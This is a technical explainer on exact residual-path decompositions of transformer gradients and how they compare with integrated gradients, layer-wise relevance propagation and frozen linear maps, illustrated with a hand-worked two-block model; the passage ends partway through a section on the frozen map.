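# Exact path decompositions of transformer attributions compared with integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

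## What attribution, completeness and the adjoint mean

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input or internal component contributed to it. In an example from Bau Lab's course page *Week 7*, a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and "France" gets a high score. Three families of methods do this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with scores that add up to a fixed total. Path decompositions carry the output's sensitivity backward through the network and split it over the routes a signal can take. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a line from a reference input to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, using a rule for each kind of operation.

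When scores must add up to a fixed total, nothing is left out or counted twice, but different methods can still disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the reference point and the quantity that the scores add up to.

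### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block adds its output to the running vector at every token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

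With x for the stream as it enters a layer, the usual "pre-normalisation" design computes

m = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = m + MLP(Norm(m))

and passes z to the next layer. Norm is a rescaling that keeps training stable. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models have RMSNorm instead, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. The place of Norm in the equations matters more here than its exact form. It sits inside the branch, so, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out, no block ever normalises the stream itself. A plain copy of x always reaches the next layer.

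Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *DepthBench* that pre-normalisation is still the predominant design, but that frontier models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are starting to adopt newer ways of connecting layers, including several parallel streams or direct access to the outputs of much earlier layers. A path decomposition for those models cannot start from the two equations above and would need its own derivation.

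Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where j runs over position i and the positions before it. W xⱼ is the value from position j, a linear function of the (normalised) stream there. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that value arrives at i, and for each i the weights sum to one. They come out of a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers with sum one, and the scores themselves depend on the streams at i and j. So a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Most of the difficulty in attributing a transformer's output goes back to that multiplication.

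The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. SiLU and GELU are smoother alternatives. Many current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies one set of numbers by another, element by element, and so introduces a second kind of product.

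The model normalises the last layer's output and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. Attribution usually targets the logit of one token, or the difference between two logits to explain why one token scored higher than another.

Since every block contributes by addition, the logit can be written as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, but the sum still holds with it if one fixes the scale at its observed value. These terms measure only direct contributions. A head in layer 20 gets full credit for the vector it adds to the stream,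 although that vector depends on everything in the nineteen layers below. Assigning that credit to earlier blocks, and finally to the input tokens, requires additional methods.

### Attributions and their totals

Let f(x) be the chosen logit as a function of the input embeddings x, with coordinates xᵢ. An attribution assigns a number φᵢ to each coordinate, and a token's score is usually the sum of φᵢ over the coordinates of its embedding. Many methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input for measuring the change in output. The all-zero vector is a common choice, and a different baseline can give quite different scores.

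Gradient times input is the simplest attribution of this kind. It multiplies each coordinate by the output's derivative with respect to it:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

An attribution is complete when its numbers sum to a stated total. The total has to be stated because the literature uses at least three different ones.

Attributions may sum to the change from a baseline, f(x) − f(x′). This is what Bau Lab means by completeness, and integrated gradients satisfies it. They may instead sum to the output f(x) itself, without a baseline, which is what layer-wise relevance propagation aims for. They may also sum to a derivative. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, splits the effect of a small edit to a model's internal state into signed terms for channels and pathways, which sum to the rate at which the output changes in the direction of the edit. Such a sum can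 be exact without measuring the size of the output. For example, if a logit is 12 but its gradient is zero at the current input, the terms in a complete decomposition of that gradient sum to zero.

Sarpong and Commey write that layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, all satisfy completeness with the change from baseline, f(x) − f(x′), as the total. But their own axiom for relevance propagation fixes the sum at f(x). The two statements agree only if f(x′) = 0, and there is no reason to expect that for a real language model and an arbitrary baseline.

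Gradient times input does not generally sum to any of these totals. Ferrando and colleagues write the tangent to f at x as ∇f(x)·x + b. The tangent equals f at x, so the attributions sum to f(x) − b, where b is the tangent's intercept. For a linear function without a constant term, b is zero and the method is complete. It is not complete for products such as f = x₁x₂, a function Sarpong and Commey use for a different purpose. At the point (1, 1), both derivatives equal 1, so each coordinate receives 1 and the sum is 2, while the output is 1 and the intercept is −1. The sum is too large because each factor receives credit for the whole product. The same double counting can occur in an attention head, which multiplies weights by values.

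### The Jacobian and its adjoint

Suppose part of a network turns a vector of n numbers into a vector of m numbers. Its Jacobian J at the current input is the m-by-n table of all the partial derivatives, and it acts as a linear map: if the input moves by a small step v, the output moves by Jv, up to an error that shrinks faster than v does. The adjoint of J is its transpose Jᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Radul, Paszke and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Linearize Once*, define it by what it does. For every input step v and every output direction λ,

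⟨λ, Jv⟩ = ⟨Jᵀλ, v⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add.

We compute the left side by pushing the step v forward through the network and measuring how far the result goes in the direction λ, and the right side by pulling λ back to the input and taking its inner product with v. For example, let J have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), let v = (1, 1), and let λ = (0, 1), which picks out the second output. Pushing forward gives Jv = (2, 4), so the second output moves by 4. Pulling back gives Jᵀλ = (1, 3), whose inner product with v is also 4.

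Both methods give the same answers but take different amounts of work. Once (1, 3) has been computed, the effect of any input step on that output takes one inner product to find. The forward computation gave the effect of a single step on both outputs. In general, a forward pass gives the effect of one source on every target, while a backward pass gives the effect of every source on one target. Attribution nearly always has one target and many sources. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide has about four million input coordinates. To assemble the gradient of one logit, the forward method needs a pass for each coordinate, while the backward method needs one pass in total. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), that pass together with the evaluation of the function takes at most about four times the operations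 of the evaluation alone. The backward method needs more memory, since the intermediate values of the forward computation must be stored until the backward pass has used them. The forward method needs fewer passes when there is one source and many targets, for instance when computing how a change in one head's output would shift all 50,000 logits of a vocabulary.

For a chain of layers, the Jacobians multiply, and the adjoint applies their transposes in reverse order, which is how backpropagation computes gradients in training. We can also push the input step forward to any middle layer, pull the output direction back to the same layer, and take the inner product there. The result is the same whichever layer we choose. Shu adds a condition that matters for transformers, which is that the meeting point must intercept every route from input to output. The residual stream at one depth, taken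 at all token positions, meets this condition, but the output of a single attention block misses the route by which the stream carries the block's input around it. That bypass needs its own term.

Shu also notes that rescaling an internal coordinate multiplies steps in it by some factor and divides gradients by the same factor, so their product is unchanged. The inner product of a gradient with a step therefore doesn't depend on the units in which a network stores its activations, unlike a raw gradient.

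### The true adjoint and the frozen adjoint

The identity holds for any linear map, and a transformer offers two natural candidates.

One is the model's actual derivative. Ordinary backpropagation computes its transpose, the true adjoint, which accounts for everything that changes with the input, including the attention weights, gates and normalisation scales as well as the values.

The other candidate comes from fixing values that the model computed at a given input. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment for toy models that have only attention blocks and no normalisation. The model runs once to record its attention weights, then runs again using the recorded weights. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. If the gates and normalisation scales are fixed in the same way, a full transformer also becomes a linear map, apart from constant bias terms. The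 transpose of that map is the frozen adjoint. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, call the direction it produces in input space a "pullback".

A single neuron shows the difference between holding a gate fixed and differentiating through it. The SiLU function is z·σ(z), where the gate σ(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At z = 2, the gate is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. If we hold the gate at 0.88, the neuron just multiplies its input by 0.88, which recovers the output of 1.76. The true derivative is about 1.09, because it has an extra term for the gate's increase with z. Multiplying it by the input gives about 2.18 instead of 1.76. However, only the true derivative correctly predicts how a small increase in z changes the output.

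According to Satkiewicz and colleagues, the frozen adjoint and the gradient coincide for linear layers and for ReLU, whose gate is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed under a small change in the input. They differ for attention, LayerNorm, SiLU and GELU, the main nonlinear parts of modern transformers. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that the frozen adjoint is the proper extension of reading off the weights of a linear model, because the gradient also includes how the weights would change with the input. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to break down an output that has already occurred, but weak if the aim is to predict a response, because the frozen map describes the network only at the input where it was frozen.

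### Two meanings of "path"

The word "path" has two unrelated senses in this literature. A residual path is a route from input to output that, at each of the network's blocks, either passes through the block or skips it along the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues obtain these paths by writing an attention-only model as a product with one factor per layer and multiplying it out, so that each term of the resulting sum is one path. With two blocks there are four paths: skip both, pass through only the lower, only the upper, or both. The input is the same on all of them.

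In the other sense, used by integrated gradients, a path is a curve through the space of inputs. It runs from the baseline x′ to x, usually in a straight line, and each point on it is a different input to the whole network. The term "path methods" normally refers to this kind of path. Below, "residual path" always means a route through blocks, and "integration path" or "the line from the baseline" means the curve through the space of inputs.

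### A miniature transformer

A network with two inputs and two blocks is small enough to work through by hand and still has the features that cause trouble:

h = u + uv

y = h + max(0, h − 2)

The residual stream is a single number that starts as u. The first block represents attention, with u as the value and v as the attention weight, and adds their product uv to the stream. The second block represents an MLP with one ReLU neuron and a bias of −2, and adds max(0, h − 2). The output y represents the logit. The example has no normalisation, and v is a free input, whereas a real model would compute it from the stream. A real attention weight also could not exceed 1, but the example sets v = 2 to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

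| Quantity | Baseline: u = 0, v = 0 | Input: u = 1, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, uv | 0 | 2 |
| Stream after attention, h | 0 | 3 |
| MLP output, max(0, h − 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Output, y | 0 | 4 |

At the input, the attention block adds 2 to the initial 1, so the stream reaches 3. The neuron exceeds its threshold by 1, so y = 3 + 1 = 4. For convenience, the example is designed so that everything is zero at the baseline, which makes the output and the change from the baseline both 4.

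There is no obvious way to assign credit for two parts of it. The product uv contributes 2, but it is zero if either factor is zero, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 2 belongs to u and how much to v. The neuron is off at the baseline, switches on at h = 2, and is on at the input, so its slope at the input differs from its slope over most of the path from the baseline.

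## Expanding the gradient over residual paths

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a logit as a product with one factor for each block. Multiplying out this product gives one term for each residual path, and the terms sum exactly to the gradient.

### From a product to a sum

Number the blocks 1 to n, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Let Fₗ be the branch of block l, including its normalisation, and let xₗ be the residual stream after that block, taken at all token positions at once:

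xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)

Let Jₗ be the Jacobian of Fₗ at the stream that the block received on this input. A small step s in xₗ₋₁ moves xₗ by s + Jₗs, so the whole block has the Jacobian I + Jₗ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let λ be the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the last stream, xₙ. It already accounts for the final normalisation and the unembedding. Pulling λ back through the blocks gives the gradient at the input:

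g = (I + J₁)ᵀ (I + J₂)ᵀ ⋯ (I + Jₙ)ᵀ λ

To multiply this out, we take either I or Jₗᵀ from each factor. Taking I means that the path skips the block, and taking Jₗᵀ means that it passes through. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ ways to choose, and for two blocks the four terms are

g = λ + J₁ᵀλ + J₂ᵀλ + J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀλ

The expansion is exact, even though the blocks are nonlinear. The nonlinearity affects only the values in each Jₗ, which change from one input to the next.

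A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks and so about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ residual paths. Backpropagation sums them all without listing them. It starts with g = λ and, at each block from last to first, replaces g with g + Jₗᵀg. Each step doubles the number of paths in the sum but requires only one multiplication by a transposed Jacobian, so 64 steps are enough.

The backward pass gives the sum over all paths, not the separate terms. To get the term for one path, we run another backward pass that follows only the branch or only the skip at each block. Grouping the paths by length also takes little compute. We keep a separate vector for each number of branches followed so far, which takes 1 + 2 + ⋯ + 64 = 2,080 multiplications for 64 blocks.

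Veit and colleagues used this expansion in 2016 to study residual networks for image recognition. They concluded that long paths contributed little in their networks, and compared a residual network to an ensemble of shallow ones. That conclusion doesn't automatically carry over to transformers, because the size of a path term depends on the trained Jacobians along it. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exponential number of paths arises in the gradient. In the forward computation, the final stream is a sum whose number of terms grows only linearly with depth.

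### Four groups of paths

Nobody can inspect 10¹⁹ terms, so the paths need grouping. Shu, in a single-author preprint, groups them by the kind of block they pass through. With A as the Jacobian of a layer's attention branch and M as that of its MLP branch, a small step v in the stream (not the input v of the miniature transformer) leaves the layer as

(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

The four terms are the skip path, the attention-only path, the MLP-only path and the mixed path. Over many layers, each term becomes a group of paths. Four backward passes are enough to separate the groups. Let G(both) be the ordinary gradient, G(attention) the gradient when the backward pass ignores all MLP branches, G(MLP) the gradient when it ignores all attention branches, and G(none) the gradient when it ignores both. Then inclusion–exclusion gives

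- skip = G(none)
- attention-only = G(attention) − G(none)
- MLP-only = G(MLP) − G(none)
- mixed = G(both) − G(attention) − G(MLP) + G(none)

and the four sum to G(both). The forward computation stays as it was in all four passes, so every Jacobian keeps its original value. This differs from deleting a block, which would change the inputs of all later blocks.

In the miniature transformer, the derivative of y with respect to u is 6. It falls to 3 without the MLP branch, to 2 without the attention branch and to 1 without either. So the skip path contributes 1, the attention-only path 3 − 1 = 2, the MLP-only path 2 − 1 = 1, and the mixed path 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

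In the 32-layer model, the skip group has one path, and the attention-only and MLP-only groups have about 4.3 billion each. Nearly all of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ paths are in the mixed group, which includes both paths that go through attention and then an MLP, and paths that go through an MLP and then attention in a later layer.

### Cancellation between pathways

Path terms have signs and can cancel. Shu measures this for a given small step in the stream. Each group i contributes tᵢ, the inner product of its gradient with the step, and the ratio

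R = (Σ tᵢ)² / Σ tᵢ²

compares the squared net effect with the sum of the squared contributions. If the contributions cancel completely, R is 0. If they are all equal, R is the number of groups. If each contribution had a random sign, R would average 1. For a small step in u, the contributions in the miniature transformer are in the proportions 1, 2, 1 and 2, so R = 36/10 = 3.6, close to the maximum of 4.

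Shu computed R for four image classifiers on 1,024 photographs of birds. He first changed the background texture slightly and recorded how the internal state responded. He then used the main part of that response as the step and compared it with random steps of the same size. Because ResNets are convolutional networks, their four groups are the routes through or around two consecutive convolutional blocks.

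| Model | R, background step | R, random steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.754 | 1.377 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.158 | 1.133 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 1.113 | 0.992 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Only ViT-B/16 shows strong cancellation. Its R of 0.284 means that the net effect is about half of what four contributions of those sizes would typically give with random signs. But random steps cancel just as much in this model, since the difference of 0.006 is within the margin of error. The cancellation therefore comes from its path gradients opposing each other and is not evidence that the network has learned to suppress backgrounds. The result for Swin-T also rules out a general claim that transformers show strong cancellation and convolutional networks do not.

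In two blocks of ResNet-18, the path through both convolutional branches accounted for 90.6% of the gradient energy, the sum of squared gradient entries over the four paths. This shows that the longest path is not always the weakest, though it doesn't refute what Veit and colleagues found for whole networks.

Shu tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on prompts that assign attributes to two named people. The step followed a direction that encodes whether the two attributes match. R was below 1 in both models. Shu found the largest opposition between the attention-only and mixed groups, both in the language models and in ViT-B/16. That pair alone lowered R by 0.262 in Qwen, 0.332 in Llama and 0.157 in ViT-B/16. The skip and MLP-only groups also opposed each other in all three models.

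Grouping terms of opposite sign hides some of this opposition. Suppose the skip path contributes 1 and two sets of MLP neurons contribute 3 and −2. The net effect is 2, and R = 4/14, or about 0.29, which indicates strong cancellation. If we merge the two sets of neurons into one MLP pathway, that pathway contributes 1. R is then 4/2 = 2, the maximum for two groups, which indicates perfect agreement even though the computation hasn't changed.

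Shu found this effect in both language models. With four groups, the matching-attribute direction showed slightly more cancellation than random directions, with R lower by 0.03 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. When he separated one eighth of the neurons in the last MLP from the rest, the gap grew to 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Llama, although the inputs, the step and the total derivative stayed the same. Most of the additional cancellation was between the selected neurons and the rest of that layer.

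Shu devised this split after seeing the weak four-group result and chose the neurons for their opposing roles, but he selected them on separate data and tested them on 256 new pairs of names. Random sets of neurons with equally strong contributions showed a much smaller change. Coarse grouping can also err in the other direction. In a ResNet-18 that classifies pets, splitting the final channels into two groups by the sign of their output weights gave an average R of 0.906 for background changes, while treating all 512 channels separately gave 9.263.

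If some components cancel part of an edit's effect, weakening them should make the effect larger. To test this, Shu selected pairs of attention heads that opposed an edit's effect on 16 development name pairs, then reduced their response to the edit by 10% on 256 other name pairs. The effect on the answer grew in both models, but by less than 0.001 logits. When the edit was a change to the prompt's actual words, the effect grew by 0.018 logits in Qwen and 0.070 in Llama. These results support the signs of the path terms, at least for components that Shu selected in advance and for small changes.

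### Why the terms do not sum to the output

The path terms sum to a derivative, and multiplying them by the input gives gradient times input, which is generally not complete. In the miniature transformer at u = 1 and v = 2, the terms are:

| Residual path | Derivative with respect to u | Derivative with respect to v |
|---|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 | 0 |
| Attention only | 2 | 1 |
| MLP only | 1 | 0 |
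| Attention, then MLP | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 |

The input v enters only through the attention product, so it has two nonzero terms. Gradient times input gives u a score of 1 × 6 = 6 and v a score of 2 × 2 = 4. The scores sum to 10, but y = 4.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions accounts for the difference. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every input by a positive number t multiplies the output by tᵏ:

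f(tx) = tᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x)

For a homogeneous function, gradient times input, summed over the inputs, equals the output multiplied by the function's degree. The method is therefore complete for functions of degree 1, but it counts a product of two inputs twice and gives zero for a constant.

At the current input the neuron is on, so y = h + (h − 2), which is

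y = 2u + 2uv − 2

The three parts have degrees 1, 2 and 0, and their values of 2, 4 and −2 add up to 4. Gradient times input weights each part by its degree and returns 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 0 × (−2) = 10. Of the excess of 6, 4 comes from counting the product twice and 2 from leaving out the negative bias.

The same differentiation shows that gradient times input has an exact meaning even for functions that are not homogeneous. It always sums to the rate at which the output changes when we scale all inputs up together. If we raise u and v by 10%, to 1.1 and 2.2, y rises from 4 to 5.04, close to the predicted increase of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The total of 10 correctly measures this rate, but not how much output there is to explain.

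A network built only from ReLU activations and bias-free linear or convolutional layers has degree 1, meaning that scaling its input by a positive t scales its output by t. Its Jacobian times its input therefore equals its output exactly, a property that *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* mentions in connection with image-denoising networks. The path terms of such a network, multiplied by the input, sum to the output. Transformers do not have degree 1 because attention and gated MLPs multiply signals together, biases have degree 0, and softmax has no fixed degree.

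### Normalisation makes the total zero

Normalisation causes a more drastic failure. Consider the final stream r just before the last normalisation. Doubling r changes nothing in the output of RMSNorm or LayerNorm, since the divisor doubles too. The logit is therefore a function of degree 0 in r, and Euler's theorem gives

Σᵢ rᵢ ∂f/∂rᵢ = 0

whatever the value of the logit.

For example, let r = (3, 4) and let the unembedding select the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The root mean square is about 3.54, so the logit is 3/3.54, or about 0.85. The gradient is about (0.181, −0.136), and multiplying it elementwise by r gives scores of 0.54 and −0.54. Raising the first coordinate increases the logit, while raising the second lowers it by increasing the divisor. The two effects cancel when both coordinates grow by the same factor.

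In practice, the total differs slightly from zero because implementations add a small constant ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. The total is then ε / (mean square + ε) times the normalised part of the logit, or about one part in 100,000 of it if the mean square is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵. A learned shift after the normalisation doesn't affect the total, because it adds a constant to the logit and so doesn't change the gradient.

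The embedding and the block outputs add up to r, so if we score each one by its inner product with the true gradient, the scores must also sum to zero (apart from ε). If one head has a positive score, some other component must have a negative one, even if every component pushes toward the predicted token before normalisation. The usual remedy is to freeze the normalisation scale.

The same argument applies to the normalisation inside each branch. If we scale the input stream x₀ at every position, the first block's branch receives the same normalised vectors and returns the same output, so J₁x₀ = 0. A residual path's total score is its term multiplied by the input and summed over all coordinates and positions. For any path through the first block, this total contains J₁x₀ and is therefore zero, regardless of what that block does. This applies to exactly half of the 2ⁿ paths. Individual tokens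 can still have large scores on those paths, but the positive and negative scores cancel.

The total for the remaining paths is usually not zero. Scaling up the embeddings enlarges the copy that skips the first block but does not change the block's output, so the second block receives a different mixture of the two. Gradient times input at the embeddings therefore measures the effect of changing that mixture, and this effect has no fixed relation to the size of the logit.

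### How far the linear prediction holds

The gradient is exact only for infinitely small steps. In the miniature transformer, reducing u from 1 with v fixed at 2 lowers y at the predicted rate of 6 until u = 2/3, where the neuron switches off and the rate falls to 3. At u = 0, the linear prediction is 4 − 6 = −2, but the actual output is 0. Products cause errors even when no neuron switches. Raising u alone by 0.1 increases y by 0.6, and raising v alone by 0.1 increases it by 0.2, but raising both increases it by 0.82.

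In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) measured both kinds of error in GPT-2-type models. Their main prompt listed countries and capitals and ended with "The capital of Spain is", and the output was the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". They added a vector to the residual stream at one layer and token position, varied its length, and recorded the output.

Two tests used a pair of directions at layer 7 and the last token. The first compared the response along each direction with a straight line fitted near zero, and the second compared the effect of adding both vectors with the sum of their separate effects. Both relative errors stayed mostly below 0.2 over the range shown and grew for larger steps. The 0.2 level is only a visual guide. The tests show that the response is nearly linear, but they don't check its slope against backpropagation.

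In a further test, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez checked the slope by multiplying the gradient from the unmodified run by each added vector and comparing this prediction with the measured change, at many layers, positions and sizes. The predictions were close to the measured changes overall, but individual sites varied more, from close agreement to a strong departure in at least one case. Some large relative errors came from sites where the vector had hardly any effect, so even a tiny absolute error was large by comparison.

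They also tested whether effects pass from layer to layer as the product of Jacobians implies. They recorded how an earlier change altered the residual stream at a middle layer, added that difference to the stream at the same layer in a clean run, and compared the later streams in the two runs. The streams matched well for changes of intermediate size and less well for large ones.

Shu's results for image classifiers follow a similar pattern. In ViT-B/16, the derivative predicted the sign of the actual change in more than 99.9% of cases for small internal steps. For edits to pet photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.936 at half strength and 0.871 at full strength.

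These experiments support using the gradient for small changes and give a reason to check it before relying on it for large ones. The GPT-2 evidence comes from prompts about capital cities, so the reliable range could be quite different for other tasks or for current models. Most of these tests also evaluate the sum over all paths. That sum could be accurate even if it contains large path terms that cancel, each of which would wrongly predict the effect of changing its path alone.

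### Expanding the function itself

To explain the output, one can expand the network's function instead of its gradient if the blocks are linear. The function is then an exact sum of 2ⁿ path functions. This expansion fails for nonlinear blocks because F₂(x + F₁(x)) generally differs from F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x)).

In the miniature transformer, the neuron receives u + uv = 1 + 2 = 3 and returns max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. It would return max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 for u alone and max(0, 2 − 2) = 0 for uv alone. The four paths therefore add up to 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, which is 1 less than the output y = 4, because the neuron returns 1 only when it receives both signals together.

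Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, keep such missing parts in an explicit remainder. A jet of order k is the Taylor polynomial of a function up to degree k, treated as a function of the point at which we expand. When a block receives a sum of several signals, they expand the block at each signal separately and take a weighted average of the expansions, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Applying this to each block in turn, and finally to the normalisation and unembedding, gives

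output = sum of the path terms + remainder

The remainder is defined as whatever the path terms miss, so the equation holds even when the paths explain the output poorly. How well they explain it depends on the size of the remainder, which generally doesn't vanish when we add higher-order terms, because the individual signals may be far from their sum. Chen and colleagues report that the remainder is often small in their experiments and that the cosine similarity between the path logits and the original logits approaches 1. However, cosine similarity ignores scale, so a high value alone doesn't show that the remainder is small.

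For networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, Chen and colleagues prove that first-order jets can reproduce the output exactly. We can do this for the miniature transformer if we treat the bias as a third signal, so that the neuron computes max(0, 1 + 2 − 2). At the positive signal u = 1, the ReLU has slope 1, and its first-order expansion is a line that returns the value of its argument. At the actual sum of 1, it gives 1, the correct output. The expansion at uv = 2 gives the same line and the same value. We can put a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and the four paths sum to

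1 + 2 + w + (1 − w) = 4

without a remainder. But any w between 0 and 1 works equally well, so exactness doesn't settle how much of the neuron's output belongs to the MLP-only path and how much to the mixed path. The labels are also less clean than they look, since both expansions take the full sum as their argument.

Chen and colleagues allow the weights to be fixed in advance or chosen to make the remainder small, and they also leave the choice of signals open. For instance, a zeroth-order expansion at a single intermediate stream gives an existing method, the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict there. Expanding a deep model into all 2ⁿ paths is impractical because the computation grows with the number of signals at which one expands, so one selects a few short paths instead.

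Such paths are functions rather than scores for one prompt, so one can evaluate them for every token in the vocabulary without text data. Chen and colleagues used this to extract tables showing which tokens promote which next tokens, and tracked how the OLMo model first strengthened and later weakened pairs such as "at least" during training. The gradient expansion cannot produce such tables because its Jacobians are specific to one input.

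## Splitting the logit with attention, gates and normalisation held fixed

The path terms of the gradient sum to a rate of change. To get terms that sum to the logit itself, we can fix the attention weights, gates and normalisation scales at the values the model computed for the prompt, then expand the resulting linear map over the same residual paths.

### Direct logit attribution

The one-step version fixes only the divisor in the final normalisation. This gives direct logit attribution, the sum of direct contributions introduced earlier. Each term is the inner product of the embedding or a block output with the target token's unembedding vector, rescaled by the fixed divisor. In the miniature transformer, the terms are 1 for the embedding, 2 for the attention block and 1 for the MLP, for a total of 4.

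The method traces hardly any of the logit back to the words of the prompt. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) points out that an embedding contributes directly only to the logit at its own position, and that later layers carry all of its influence on later positions. In "The capital of France is", the word "France" therefore scores zero, and the credit for "Paris" stays with the heads and MLPs that wrote to the residual stream at "is". To trace that credit back to "France", we have to split the score of each head and MLP in turn, which requires holding more of the network fixed.

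### Turning the network into an affine map

Normalisation, attention and the MLP each multiply a linear function of the residual stream by a factor that depends on the input. If that factor is held fixed, each component is linear in the stream.

With its divisor fixed, RMSNorm multiplies the stream xⱼ at position j by a constant diagonal matrix Dⱼ. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that step is already linear.

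With its attention weights fixed, a head's output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W Dⱼ xⱼ

which is linear in the streams. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at each position j, both of them linear functions of the normalised stream. Queries and keys have no other role, so they drop out of the calculation once we fix the weights.

A gated MLP computes a "gate" projection and an "up" projection of the normalised stream. It applies a nonlinear function such as SiLU to the gate projection, multiplies the result element by element with the up projection, and sends the product through a "down" matrix. If we fix the output of the nonlinear function, the MLP reduces to the up matrix, a constant diagonal matrix and the down matrix, applied in that order. In an MLP without a separate gate projection, we fix the factor σ(z) in SiLU's z·σ(z), or the matching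 factor in GELU.

Every block now has the form

xₗ = (I + Bₗ) xₗ₋₁ + bₗ

where Bₗ is a constant matrix and bₗ collects the block's biases. Let λ be the target's unembedding vector, rescaled by the fixed final divisor. For two blocks,

logit = λᵀ(I + B₂)(I + B₁)x₀ + λᵀ(I + B₂)b₁ + λᵀb₂ + c

where c is any constant added after the last block. Multiplying out the first term gives the four residual paths from the embeddings. The bias b₁ enters the stream at block 1, so it has two paths of its own, one through block 2 and one around it. With n blocks, there are 2ⁿ paths from the embeddings and 2ⁿ − 1 from the biases. Together with c they sum exactly to the logit, because fixing a quantity at the value it already has doesn't change the output.

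One backward pass from λ sums all the paths, as with the gradient, but with Bₗ in place of Jₗ. A token's score is the inner product of its embedding with the vector that reaches the input. A bias's score is the inner product of bₗ with the backward vector just after block l.

Holding the divisor fixed also stops normalisation from making the gradient-times-input attributions sum to zero. In the earlier example with the stream (3, 4), the first coordinate now gets the whole logit of 0.85, and the second gets 0 instead of −0.54.

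*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) builds this map for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method computes the Jacobian by automatic differentiation, treating the normalisation divisors, gates and attention weights as constants. Multiplying this Jacobian by the input embeddings reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, applied to the same embeddings, does not closely reproduce the output. The sum has no bias terms because the method requires linear layers without biases, as in many open-weight models.

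### Why the frozen map differs from the gradient

Satkiewicz and colleagues write the network as f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) is the matrix the network applies at input x. (Biases fit into this form if we append a constant 1 to the input.) By the product rule, a small step s changes the output by

W(x)s + (the change in W caused by s) x

The frozen map keeps only the first part.

If we freeze v at 2 in the miniature transformer, we therefore predict that changing v has no effect. But setting v to 0 lowers y from 4 to 1.

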